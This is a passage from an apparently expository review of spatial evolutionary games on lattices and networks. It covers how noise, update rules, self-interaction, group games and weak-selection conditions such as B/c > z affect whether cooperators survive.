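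These results come mostly from the one-parameter game. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) instead varies both the cost-to-benefit ratio and the noise. It finds a diamond-shaped region where both strategies coexist, which becomes much smaller when players have six or more neighbours. In *Social dilemmas in off-lattice populations* (2021), where players have no fixed lattice sites, more noise made cooperation more likely even at higher temptations.

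### Who starts the copying

Wu and Holme compared ordinary pairwise imitation, in which the learner starts the process, with a reversed version, in which a player tries to pass its own strategy to a random neighbour. Both versions used the same formula for the probability of copying. Cooperators survived at higher temptations and over a wider range of noise in the ordinary version.

This result is surprising because the two versions should be identical if everyone has the same number of neighbours and each active player is drawn independently at random, which makes every pairing of learner and model equally likely in both. But Wu and Holme went through the whole population in a shuffled order each round. Everyone therefore revises exactly once per round when learners start the process, whereas when models start it, some players face several attempts to convert them and others face none.

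The difference must therefore come from the order of updating, not from who starts the copying. On graphs where some players have many more neighbours than others, who starts the copying matters in its own right, because well-connected players are more likely to be picked as the random neighbour.

### Games played in groups

In a public goods game on a lattice, each player and its neighbours form a group with a common pot. Players usually take part in their own group and in those of all their neighbours. The return is the amount a contributor gets back from each unit it puts in, and it equals the multiplication factor divided by the group size. If the return is below 1, contributing lowers a player's own payoff.

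Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, looked for the lowest return at which cooperators survive. When players on a square lattice played in pairs, this threshold was lowest at moderate noise and rose to 1 as the noise level K approached 0, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they played in groups of five, the threshold kept falling as K approached 0, so no noise level above zero was best. The same change occurred on the honeycomb lattice and on a random graph without triangles. On the triangular lattice, low noise was best for both pairs and groups of seven.

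Szolnoki and colleagues explain that groups connect players who are not neighbours. On a square lattice, the players to the north and east of a player have no direct link, but they contribute to the same pot. Larger groups therefore have much the same effect as adding triangles to the graph.

*Cooperation in regular lattices* suggests that taking part in neighbours' groups matters more than group size. In one version of the game, equivalent to a donation game with self-interaction, players on a square lattice still formed groups of five, but each scored only in the group centred on itself. At K = 0.001, cooperators on the square lattice died out at every return below 1, while those on the kagome lattice survived at returns between 1/2 and 1.

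When players also scored in their neighbours' groups, the order reversed. At K = 0.001 and a return of 0.8, the share of cooperators was about 0.54 on the square lattice and 0.22 on the kagome lattice. However, cooperation needed larger initial clusters on the square lattice. When just 10 per cent of players cooperated initially, cooperation survived only on the kagome lattice.

The version in which players score only in their own group also has an exception to the triangle rule. On the honeycomb lattice, which has no triangles, some cooperators survived at K = 0.001 and returns between 1/2 and 1. Their clusters were left over from the starting state and could neither grow nor be invaded.

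### Random payoffs

Noise can affect the payoffs instead of the decision to copy. *Randomness enhances cooperation* (Perc, 2006) describes simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs varied randomly and players copied each other almost without error. The share of cooperators was highest when the random variations were of intermediate size.

*Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* (2007) explains this by the order of the payoffs. When the temptation is small, modest random payoff changes can occasionally make mutual cooperation yield more than exploiting a cooperator, which removes the defectors' advantage. Larger changes can also make mutual defection yield more than mutual cooperation, which helps defectors.

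Random payoffs may also act much like the noise K. In pairwise imitation, a player in effect copies a neighbour whenever the neighbour's payoff lead plus a random error is positive. This error has a standard deviation of about 1.81K. If each of a player's four payoffs varies independently and uniformly by up to σ in either direction, the error in comparing two players' totals has a standard deviation of about 1.63σ. Random payoffs of size σ should therefore resemble a noise of about K = 0.9σ. Since Perc used a square lattice, where cooperation needs some noise, one would expect cooperation to peak at an intermediate σ.

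### When the noise level itself evolves

If cooperation depends on the noise level K, it matters whether a population would reach a favourable K by itself. Szolnoki and colleagues gave each player its own K. When a player compared itself with a neighbour, it could copy the neighbour's strategy, the neighbour's K, both or neither, with a probability that depended on the player's current K.

As long as cooperators and defectors coexisted, one value of K displaced all others. On a square lattice of a million players with b = 1.05 and five initial values of K, this took about 1,000 rounds. The surviving value was always slightly lower than the one that would maximize the share of cooperators if everyone used the same K. Players copied whatever had earned more, so this happened without any population-level selection for cooperation.

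The outcome on the kagome lattice depended on the starting values of K. An earlier paper on the same model, *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2009), suggested that the lowest available K should win there. The fuller study found this at high temptations, but at b = 1.1, populations that started with K below 0.038 moved towards zero, while those that started above it moved towards 0.212. When the initial values covered the whole range, K = 0.212 won.

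This process works only while both strategies are present. In one run on the square lattice, all the initial values of K were too low or too high for cooperation, and cooperators died out after 2,600 rounds. Every player then earned nothing, so the values of K spread or disappeared by chance. When Szolnoki and colleagues added rare random changes of strategy, selection continued even at b = 1.1, above the highest critical temptation, and favoured a K of about 0.25.

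One suggestion is to use the surviving value of K in simulations that need a fixed K. That would be less arbitrary than picking a number, but it would also favour cooperation, because the surviving value is close to the best one for cooperators. The surviving value also changes with the temptation b and with the graph. In preliminary runs where players could also copy each other's b, low values of b spread first, so the population moved towards a game with a weaker dilemma or none.

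### Why simple approximations fail

Simulations are slow, so researchers often use approximate equations. The simplest method that takes neighbours into account is the pair approximation. It tracks how often two neighbours both cooperate, both defect or differ, and assumes that sites further apart are related only through the pairs between them.

On the square lattice, the pair approximation gives a critical temptation of 2 as K approaches 0, but simulations give 1. In the approximation, when cooperators are rare, a defector next to one almost never has a second cooperating neighbour, so it earns b. Cooperators earn whole numbers, so without noise their rank relative to that defector can change only when b is a whole number. The approximation predicts that cooperators can spread as long as those with two cooperating neighbours outscore the defectors beside them, which they do for any b below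 2.

The newest cooperator at the tip of a cluster has only one cooperating neighbour, but the pair approximation gives it the same chance of having others as any other cooperator. The same error arises on a random graph without short loops, even though the approximation's neglect of loops should matter less there.

Approximations become more accurate when they track larger groups of sites. On the square lattice, blocks of four sites are enough to give the correct limit of 1. At K = 0.4, blocks of nine give a critical temptation of 1.066, close to the simulated 1.073. On the random graph without triangles, Vukov and colleagues got the wrong limit with clusters of five and eight sites, and needed clusters of eleven to get the correct one. On the kagome lattice, three sites are enough to give the correct limit of 3/2, because a single triangle contains the main mechanism. All these approximations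 become more accurate as noise increases.

### What does not depend on the details

The critical temptation changes with almost every feature of the model, but how cooperators die out near it varies much less. Just below the critical temptation, the few remaining cooperators form small colonies that move, split, merge and disappear. Infections behave similarly in simple epidemic models, where they pass between neighbours, die out locally and cannot reappear once they are gone everywhere.

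Physicists group such processes under the name directed percolation, after models of a fluid seeping through a porous material in one direction. On a two-dimensional lattice, the share of cooperators near the threshold is proportional to

(critical temptation − b)^0.58.

With an exponent of 0.58, halving the distance to the critical temptation cuts the share of cooperators by about a third. Szabó and Tőke measured exponents of 0.56 at K = 0.1 and about 0.6 at K = 0.5, both consistent with 0.58 within their margins of error. Simulations without self-interaction at K = 0.4 give the same exponent, although the critical temptation is far lower.

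The contrast between thresholds and exponents is clearest in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, where Villegas and Meloni (2026) compared a two-player game with a three-player game on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 players. They fixed the temptation at 1.1 and varied S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Cooperators survived when S was above 0.038 in the two-player game, but needed S above 0.262 in the three-player game. Both thresholds would be 0 in a well-mixed population, so at this noise level (K = 1) the lattice made it harder for cooperators to survive.

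At their thresholds, the two games behaved almost identically. Villegas and Meloni started hundreds of millions of two-player runs and tens of millions of three-player runs from a single cooperator. The chance that any cooperators were left after time t fell as t^(−0.44) in the two-player game and t^(−0.45) in the three-player game. The corresponding exponent for directed percolation in two dimensions is 0.45.

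The exponents depend on the dimension of the graph. On the ring, Vukov and colleagues found the exponents of one-dimensional directed percolation. On random graphs, the share of cooperators is proportional to the distance from the critical temptation.

Researchers can use these regularities to locate a threshold accurately, but not to predict where it lies. The regularities also explain why thresholds are hard to measure. On a two-dimensional lattice, each halving of the distance to the threshold makes the population take about two and a half times as long to settle, and fluctuations become larger and extend further. On a small grid, such a fluctuation can wipe out cooperators at a temptation value at which they would survive on a large grid, so the critical temptation looks lower than it is.

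## Exact rules when payoffs matter little

At moderate noise, researchers have to estimate critical temptations using simulations or approximations. When noise is very high, players copy each other almost at random, and mathematicians can calculate exactly whether the small remaining influence of payoffs helps cooperators or defectors. They call this limit weak selection.

In these models, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness, 1 + δ × payoff, where the strength of selection δ is close to zero. Under pairwise imitation, the strength of selection is 1/K, so weak selection means very large K.

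Most of the results concern the donation game with benefit B and cost c. A player with n cooperators among its z neighbours earns Bn − cz if it cooperates and Bn if it defects.

Without mutation, a finite population eventually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, takes over. If payoffs had no effect, each of the N players would be equally likely to have its strategy take over, so this chance would be 1/N. Selection is said to favour cooperation if payoffs raise the chance above 1/N.

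### One extra cooperating neighbour

The best-known result is for death-birth updating. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, with chances proportional to their fitness. In social terms, a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for successful ones. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection then favours cooperation if

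B/c > z.

With eight neighbours, the benefit must therefore be more than eight times the cost, which is twice the ratio required for straight fronts under imitate-the-best.

Ohtsuki and colleagues used the pair approximation. Copying neighbours produces clusters even if payoffs have no effect, because each new copy appears next to its original. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) explains that under weak selection this clustering settles long before the overall share of cooperators, x, changes much. A cooperator's neighbour then cooperates with probability [1 + (z − 2)x]/(z − 1), which is 1/(z − 1) higher than the probability for a defector's neighbour, (z − 2)x/(z − 1).

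Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site. Both played with the player who died, so that game gives neither an extra cooperating partner. Among its other z − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector does. The cooperator therefore gains an extra B but loses c in each of its z games, so it does better if B > zc.

Szabó and Fáth point out the similarity to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives can spread if B/c exceeds 1/r, where r measures how closely related they are. Here 1/z takes the place of r.

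The pair approximation assumes an infinite population and a network without triangles. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, Chen (2011) proved the rule without either assumption for all sufficiently large networks on which everyone has z neighbours. Triangles do not affect this threshold, although they matter a great deal at low noise.

Chen's formula also gives the size of the effect. With 100 players, four neighbours each, B = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises from 1 per cent to about 1.03 per cent. Selection favours cooperation, but the cooperator's strategy still disappears in nearly 99 runs out of 100.

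The starting arrangement matters much less than under imitate-the-best. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) shows that on large networks the required ratio is close to z for any number and arrangement of cooperators. Careful placement can make much of a difference only on very small networks.

### Tracing common ancestors

In *Games on graphs*, Allen and Nowak (2014) give another proof of the rule for networks that look the same from every player's position, such as lattices whose opposite edges are joined. Their proof also shows why other update rules give different results.

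Start from a cooperator and take n random steps along the links. Let s(n) be the probability that the player at the end cooperates, so s(0) = 1. That player pays c if it cooperates, and it receives B from each cooperator one step further on. Its expected payoff per game is

f(n) = B s(n + 1) − c s(n).

Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes for the sites next to it. Its competitors are the other neighbours of those sites, two steps away. Selection favours cooperation if f(0) > f(2), that is, if

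B[s(1) − s(3)] > c[s(0) − s(2)].

Because payoffs matter so little, the probabilities s(n) can be calculated as if they had no effect. Two players have the same strategy if no mutation has occurred since their most recent common ancestor. Allen and Nowak trace ancestors back along the links and let the mutation rate approach zero. They find that s(n) − s(n + 1) is proportional to Np(n) − 1, where p(n) is the probability that n random steps lead back to the starting point.

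With no steps, the walk is certainly at its starting point, so p(0) = 1. One step always leads away, so p(1) = 0. The second step retraces the first with probability 1/z, so p(2) = 1/z. Adding the differences gives

- s(0) − s(2) proportional to (N − 1) − 1 = N − 2
- s(1) − s(3) proportional to −1 + (N/z − 1) = N/z − 2

The exact condition for a population of N players is therefore

B/c > (N − 2)/(N/z − 2).

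With 100 players, the required ratio is 4.26 for four neighbours and 9.33 for eight. With 10,000 players, the ratios are 4.002 and 8.01. No ratio is high enough if each player's neighbours make up half the population or more, which includes the case where everyone is everyone else's neighbour.

### How the update rule changes the threshold

Under pairwise imitation, a cooperator competes directly with its neighbours, so the condition becomes f(0) > f(1). This is equivalent to −B > c(N − 1), which is impossible when B and c are positive. Weak selection therefore never favours cooperation, however large the benefit.

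Counting neighbours gives the same result for a large population. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the defector has the cooperator as a cooperating neighbour. This cancels the one extra cooperating neighbour that the cooperator gets from clustering. Both receive the same benefits on average, but only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others.

Birth-death updating has the same outcome. Under this rule, a player is chosen from the whole population to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

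A third rule, which this literature calls imitation updating, lets a random player choose among its neighbours and itself, with chances proportional to fitness. It resembles the payoff-weighted copying described earlier, except that payoffs barely matter. Some of the competition is now between direct neighbours, where cooperators pay the cost and gain nothing in return. In a large population the threshold rises to

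B/c > z + 2,

and with 100 players it is 6.56 for four neighbours and 11.98 for eight.

Allen and Nowak also consider rules under which payoffs affect who dies. If a random player reproduces and is more likely to replace its less successful neighbours, the threshold is again z. If unsuccessful players die more often across the whole population and a random neighbour fills the gap, no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. These two-step rules can favour cooperation only if payoffs influence the second choice, which is made among neighbours.

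In Allen and Nowak's view, cooperation fails under birth-death updating because a cooperator's immediate neighbours receive slightly more help than the cooperator itself. A common explanation is that players compete with the same neighbours they help. Allen and Nowak consider this incomplete, because cooperation still fails if players help one set of neighbours and compete with another.

Under death-birth updating, having separate neighbourhoods for playing and copying does change the threshold. In a large population, the threshold is the number of partners times the number of players one may copy, divided by the number who are both. If the smaller neighbourhood lies inside the larger one, this equals the size of the larger. The threshold is therefore a ratio of 8 whether players play with eight neighbours and copy from the nearest four, or play with the nearest four and copy from eight.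 Having more players to copy than to play with thus raises the threshold, whereas it helped cooperation in the model by Eshel, Sansone and Shaked.

### The threshold for the weak dilemma

For a general two-player game, Allen and Nowak use a theorem by Tarnita and colleagues. Under weak selection, cooperation is favoured if

σR + S > T + σP,

where the structure coefficient σ depends on the network and the update rule but not on the payoffs. "Favoured" now means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare, this is the same as saying that cooperators make up more than half the population on average.

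In Nowak and May's weak dilemma, R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, so the condition is b < σ. In large populations without self-interaction, σ has the following values:

| Update rule | σ | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | (z + 1)/(z − 1) | 1.667 | 1.286 |
| Imitation updating | (z + 3)/(z + 1) | 1.4 | 1.222 |
| Pairwise imitation, birth-death | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values mark the point where cooperators fall below one half. They are not critical temptations, because cooperators may survive well beyond that point.

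Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, proved a result for infinite lattices in three or more dimensions. When selection is small, the well-mixed equation for a game with adjusted payoffs determines which strategies survive. The payoff for cooperating with a defector changes from S to S + θ, and the temptation payoff changes from T to T − θ. θ depends on the game, the update rule and the chances that lines of ancestry meet.

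Durrett's formulas and the meeting probabilities give three ranges of b for the weak dilemma on a cubic lattice (z = 6) under death-birth updating. Cooperators take over if b is below about 1.24, both strategies persist up to about 2.1, and cooperators die out above that. The cooperators' share falls to one half at b = 7/5, as the structure coefficient predicts. For a network with the same number of neighbours but hardly any loops, the pair approximation also gives a halfway point of 7/5, but cooperators survive up to b = 7. The halfway point thus depends only on z, while the value of b at which cooperators die out also depends heavily on how the network is connected.

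Under birth-death updating, θ is negative when b is above 1 and positive when b is below 1, so cooperators die out above b = 1 and take over below it. The halfway point and the critical temptation therefore coincide. The pair approximation gives the same adjustment for pairwise imitation. The threshold of 1 agrees with the square-lattice simulations, where the critical temptation approached 1 as K grew. The simulations support the result but the theory does not prove it for that lattice, because Durrett's theorem does not cover two-dimensional lattices.

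### Adding a game against oneself

Exact formulas also show how much self-interaction lowers these thresholds and how much reluctance to change strategy raises them. Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 study, gave a player's game against itself a weight w and its games with neighbours a combined weight of 1 − w. In the same way, the player's own strategy had a weight h when it chose whom to copy, and its neighbours shared the remaining 1 − h. Under death-birth updating in a large population, cooperation is favoured if

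B/c > z(1 + h) / [1 − h + (z − 1)w + (z + 1)wh].

If players are not reluctant to change (h = 0), the threshold is z/[1 + (z − 1)w]. In Nowak and May's model, w = 1/(z + 1), so the threshold is (z + 1)/2, compared with z when w = 0. With eight neighbours, it falls from 8 to 4.5.

Without self-interaction (w = 0), the threshold is z(1 + h)/(1 − h), which rises with reluctance, h. If a player's own strategy counts as much as each neighbour's, h = 1/(z + 1) and the threshold is z + 2. Imitation updating is therefore a special case of this model.

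Reluctance raises the threshold because the player weighs its own payoff against those of its neighbours. If players instead skipped some updates at random, evolution would slow down but the threshold would stay the same.

The next table applies these results, and the corresponding ones of Allen and Nowak, to large populations with eight neighbours. The game against oneself has the same weight as each game with a neighbour:

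| Update rule | B/c must exceed, without self-interaction | With self-interaction | b must be below, without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 8 | 4.5 | 1.286 | 1.571 |
| Imitation updating | 10 | 5 | 1.222 | 1.5 |
| Pairwise imitation, birth-death | no ratio is enough | 9 | 1 | 1.25 |

Under pairwise imitation, self-interaction makes cooperation possible only by making it profitable for the cooperator itself. In nine games, a cooperator loses 9c and gets B back from the game against itself, so when B/c is above 9, cooperating raises its payoff whatever its neighbours do. The limit of 1.25 in the weak dilemma does not come from spatial structure either, because in a well-mixed population with self-interaction, cooperators also make up half the population at b = 1 + 2/z, which is 1.25 for eight neighbours.

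When self-interaction and reluctance are equally strong (w = h), the threshold on a square lattice falls as both increase. If reluctance is three times as strong as self-interaction (h = 3w), the threshold first rises and then falls as both increase. With four neighbours in a large population, it rises from 4 to about 4.5 at w = 0.09, returns to 4 at w = 0.2 and keeps falling.

The reversal occurs because the two effects reinforce each other. When both weights are small, the term (z + 1)wh in the formula is tiny, so reluctance has the larger effect. As the weights grow, this term grows faster than the others and lowers the threshold.

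In the "self-interaction learning" of Zeng and colleagues, a single link from each player to itself produces both effects. If this link has weight ℓ and each link to a neighbour has weight 1, their formula for networks where every player has z neighbours is the same as that of Wang and colleagues with w = h = ℓ/(z + ℓ).

Zeng and colleagues prove that any self-link lowers the threshold if players have more than two neighbours but fewer than half the population. On a square lattice of 100 players, a self-link of weight 1.39 lowers the threshold from 4.26 to 2.80. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, a weak self-link raises the threshold but a strong one lowers it.

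When each player's neighbours make up more than half the population, weak selection without self-links can favour spite, in which players lower their own payoff to harm others. A strong enough self-link makes weak selection favour cooperation instead.

On uneven networks, the result depends on which players have self-links. In a star, one central player is linked to all the others, who are not linked to each other. Without self-links, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If only the outer players have self-links of weight 1, the threshold in a large star is 3. If only the central player has a self-link, selection favours spite.

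### Mutation and uneven links

Mutation breaks up clusters, so it makes cooperation harder to sustain. Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, calculated how likely neighbours are to share an ancestor with no mutation since. For an infinite square lattice with four neighbours per player, their formula and Allen and Nowak's condition for death-birth updating together give a threshold of about 4.3 if 1 per cent of new players receive a random strategy, and 5.6 if 10 per cent do. So people who experiment often would need a noticeably higher benefit than the simple rule suggests.

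Unequal links can lower the threshold. If a player has half its interactions with one of its four neighbours and splits the rest equally among the other three, Allen and Nowak's formula replaces z = 4 with an effective number of 3. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends this idea to all networks where every player's link weights add up to the same total.

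When some players have more links than others, the average number of neighbours can be a poor guide to the threshold. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives a general method for calculating the threshold from how long lines of ancestry take to meet. Joining the centres of two large stars lowers it from infinity to 5/2. With many stars joined at their centres, it falls to 3/2, which is less than the average number of neighbours.

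Researchers have since applied similar methods to games played in groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) derives fixation probabilities for both the donation game and the public goods game on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours. Triangles matter again in the public goods game, where Wang, Li and Szolnoki report that the exact threshold depends on the clustering coefficient. The pair approximation misses this dependence.

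### How weak selection has to be

The proofs apply as δ approaches zero, and how small it must be in practice depends on the model. Allen, Traulsen and colleagues require δ to be much smaller than 1/m, where m is the number of players who affect one player's fitness. For death-birth updating, they count everyone within three steps, which is 24 other players on a square lattice with four neighbours and 48 with eight. If payoffs are averaged over games, δ should therefore be well below 0.04 with four neighbours and 0.02 with eight.

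Wang, Li and Szolnoki illustrate the difference with the weak dilemma at a temptation of b = 1.7, using death-birth updating on a 100-by-100 lattice. At δ = 0.01, the pattern looked like random drift and one strategy soon took over. At δ = 0.1, where payoffs matter more, cooperators and defectors coexisted, with their shares fluctuating around a steady level. Cooperators survived even though 1.7 is above the threshold for both four and eight neighbours, so selection does not favour cooperation in the weak limit.

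Roca and colleagues simulated pairwise imitation on a lattice with eight neighbours at K = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. As K rose, the lattice affected the outcome less, and its effects on the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt became more alike. They concluded that results for weak and strong selection are not comparable.

In simulations of pairwise imitation at lower noise, cooperators survived at some temptations above 1 and could do better with eight neighbours than with four. The weak-selection rules predict neither result.

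Exact results for stronger selection are rare because the number of calculations grows exponentially with the population. Wang, Li and Szolnoki note that exact results are feasible only for special structures such as stars. Even under weak selection, the exact method for arbitrary networks has so far handled only about 5,000 players, whereas a laptop can simulate 160,000.

Simulations are still the main way to test whether a weak-selection result holds more widely. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) studies games whose payoffs can change over time. It reports that outcomes became increasingly complicated in simulations under strong selection (δ = 1) on networks of 50 players.

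## Changing several assumptions together

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm test the Nowak and May result one assumption at a time in *Robustness and fragility*. They start from the usual setting of b = 1.85, on an 81-by-81 grid where 90 per cent of players cooperate at first and about 32 per cent in the long run. Each change below is made to that model alone:

| Change to the model | Result at b = 1.85 |
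|---|---|
| Players choose at random 4% of the time | about 15% cooperate |
| Players choose at random 5% of the time | about 3% cooperate |
| No game against oneself | cooperation cannot spread |
| Players revise one after another | no cooperation survives |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | cooperation cannot spread |

If nearly everyone cooperates at the start, some clusters of cooperators can survive when an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma replaces the weak one, or when self-interaction is removed. Adding a little randomness to players' choices then eliminates these clusters.

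When players rarely choose at random, the grid settles into one of two long-lasting states, in which either nearly everyone defects or both strategies coexist. The starting share of cooperators largely determines which state comes first. The 15 per cent figure applies to the state of coexistence. Random choices will eventually move the grid from one state to the other, but this can take an extremely long time.

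The textbook then makes all the changes at once, with 5 per cent random choice and a lower temptation of b = 1.3. Only a quarter of the players cooperate at the start, but more than half do in the long run.

### Why cooperation survives at b = 1.3

The outcomes at 1.85 and 1.3 differ largely because of how straight fronts between cooperators and defectors move. Suppose mutual defection gives each player P and players also play against themselves. A defector on the front has three cooperating neighbours and plays six games against defectors, including one against itself, so it earns 3b + 6P. The cooperator opposite earns 6. Cooperators therefore advance only if b is below 2 − 2P, which is 1.8 when P = 0.1.

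The same kind of comparison gives a limit for every version of the model:

| Version | Cooperators advance along straight fronts |
|---|---|
| Nowak and May's model | b below 2 |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 | b below 1.8 |
| Players revise one after another | b below 1.75 |
| No self-interaction | b below 1.667 |
| All three changes | b below 1.4 |

The usual temptation of 1.85 is below the limit only in the original model. It lies between 9/5 and 2, a range in which cooperators and defectors can invade each other and which exists only with self-interaction. A temptation of 1.3 is below all five limits.

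Random choice reduces cooperation because it creates defectors inside clusters of cooperators, and at b = 1.85 these defectors keep spreading. At b = 1.3 they stay contained even with the other three changes in place, because a defector at the corner of a block of defectors earns 6.8, less than the 7 earned by the cooperator diagonally outside it.

Testing one change at a time can also make a result look more robust than it is. At b = 1.5, cooperators still advance after any one of the three changes in the table, but not after all three. The textbook's combined run avoids this problem, but it is a single example at one temptation value, so it does not show where cooperation starts to fail. The front calculation suggests that this happens near b = 1.4.

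### The same lattice with another copying rule

All these versions use the imitate-the-best rule. A comparison on the square lattice with four neighbours and no self-interaction shows that replacing this rule with pairwise imitation affects the results more than any of the other changes.

Under imitate-the-best, a two-by-two block of cooperators can grow if b is below 2, because each member earns 2 and each defector beside the block earns b. Under pairwise imitation with noise K = 0.4, cooperators die out once b exceeds 1.073.

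The gap is just as wide in the donation game. Each member of the block earns 2B − 4c and each defector beside the block earns B, so the block grows if the benefit is more than 4 times the cost. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, simulated the same game under pairwise imitation at K = 0.1. Cooperators survived only if c/(B − c) was below 0.0211, so the benefit had to be more than about 48 times the cost. A more favourable noise level would lower that figure, but probably not to near 4.

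With eight neighbours, the difference between the copying rules is smaller but still large. Under imitate-the-best, straight fronts of cooperators advance up to b = 5/3, while in Wu and Holme's simulations of pairwise imitation at K = 0.01, cooperators survived only up to about b = 1.2. The models also differ in timing, but the front limit falls only from 5/3 to 3/2 when players revise one at a time, so timing explains only part of the gap. At b = 1.3, where cooperators survived four changes at once, changing the copying rule alone would probably eliminate them.

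### A survey of four games

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, compared copying rules across a much wider set of games. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. In steps of 0.05, they varied T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 0 to 2, and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, from −1 to 1. They ran each of the resulting 1,681 games 100 times, with 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds.

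The four groups of games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Snowdrift game, the Stag Hunt and the Harmony game, in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. Players had four, six or eight neighbours and did not play against themselves. For comparison, Roca and colleagues placed players on random networks with the same number of neighbours each. This separates two effects of a lattice, which limits the number of partners a player has and makes many of those partners neighbours of each other.

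Their main stochastic rule was the replicator rule. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if it has earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large well-mixed population this rule leads to the replicator equation, so any departure from that equation on a lattice must come from the structure. The table compares it with imitate-the-best on lattices with six or eight neighbours:

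| Game | Well-mixed population | Effect of the lattice, replicator rule | Effect of the lattice, imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | all cooperate | none | none |
| Stag Hunt | depends on the starting share | more cooperation | almost full cooperation |
| Snowdrift | both strategies coexist | less cooperation | more cooperation overall |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | all defect | hardly any | more cooperation |

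Two other stochastic rules gave the same pattern, though payoff-weighted copying weakened the effects. Checking all neighbours instead of one made little difference. Imitate-the-best was the only rule that clearly raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Timing had a negligible effect under the replicator rule, but under imitate-the-best it mattered, mainly in Snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3.

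In their later review, Roca and colleagues report that population structure has almost no effect on any of the four games when players choose best replies instead of imitating. The exception is the Stag Hunt on a lattice, where structure increases cooperation if fewer than half the players cooperate at the start and reduces it if more than half do.

### Why triangles matter

With four neighbours, the square lattice has no triangles, and it gave results similar to those of the random network. With six or eight neighbours, about 40 per cent of the pairs of a player's neighbours on the lattice are themselves neighbours, and the results differed sharply from those of the random network. Rewiring 1 per cent of the lattice's links at random, which shortens paths across the network but leaves most triangles in place, changed almost nothing. Roca and colleagues use the difference between neighbourhood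 sizes to explain an old disagreement. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod found in 2001 that random networks supported cooperation as well as lattices did, but they used four neighbours. Ifti and colleagues, who found that clustering was essential, used lattices with eight or more.

A Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65 shows how triangles of mutual neighbours help cooperation spread. In a well-mixed population, cooperators earn more than defectors only if they make up over 65 per cent of the players, so a population that starts with half cooperating ends in defection. On the lattice with eight neighbours, cooperators took over from the same start under the replicator rule. Cooperation spreads from places that by chance contain more than 65 per cent cooperators. A defector that copies a cooperator in such a place already shares many of that cooperator's neighbours, so most of its own neighbours cooperate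 too.

In the Snowdrift game the same crowding of cooperators has the opposite effect, because defecting is most advantageous where many others cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating at any local share of cooperators, so Roca and colleagues expect crowding to have no effect there. This reasoning assumes that a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have equal shares of cooperators around them. The cooperator usually has slightly more, which is how cooperators survive under pairwise imitation.

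Imitate-the-best avoids the problem because it is deterministic. Fronts stay straight and advance by one row each round, so a single comparison of payoffs can decide the outcome for the whole population. Cooperators advance if T − S is below 5/3 with eight neighbours, or below 2 with six.

### Hauert's broader claim

An earlier survey, Christoph Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (2002), was more optimistic. It reported that space often promotes cooperation, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma "for a small but important parameter range". Hauert described the general conclusions as rather robust. They held for four and eight neighbours and appeared "almost independent of the update rule of the lattice".

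Roca and colleagues object that Hauert's simulations were too short. He ran grids of 51 by 51 players for 24 generations and averaged the results over the next 24. For stochastic rules, populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle. Hauert stopped early so that a strategy would not have time to spread around the grid and meet itself, and he acknowledged that this tended to overstate the share of the rarer strategy. The critics reply that he should have dealt with the limits of a small grid by using a larger one. They also fault him for comparing lattices only with well-mixed populations, because that comparison cannot separate the effect of space from the effect of having few partners.

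Both objections are sound, but the disagreement about copying rules is smaller than it looks. Hauert used "update rule of the lattice" to mean whether players revise together or one at a time. He treated the players' own copying rule separately and wrote that randomness in it had a far greater influence, bringing results closer to those of a well-mixed population. He found that cooperators could hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma under payoff-weighted copying. In their later review, Roca and colleagues nevertheless attribute to him the view that the effect of lattices was almost independent of the update rule.

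The remaining disagreement is partly about how to measure success. With four neighbours, *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* gives T < 2 + 2S as the condition for small clusters to grow under imitate-the-best. A quarter of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in the later survey's range meet this condition. Under pairwise imitation at K = 0.1, the thresholds given above suggest that cooperators survive in only about a thousandth of them, a region that a survey sampling games in steps of 0.05 would miss. It is reasonable to say both that the effect is negligible across all the games and that it exists in those where the temptation and the loss from being exploited are both small.

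### The Snowdrift game

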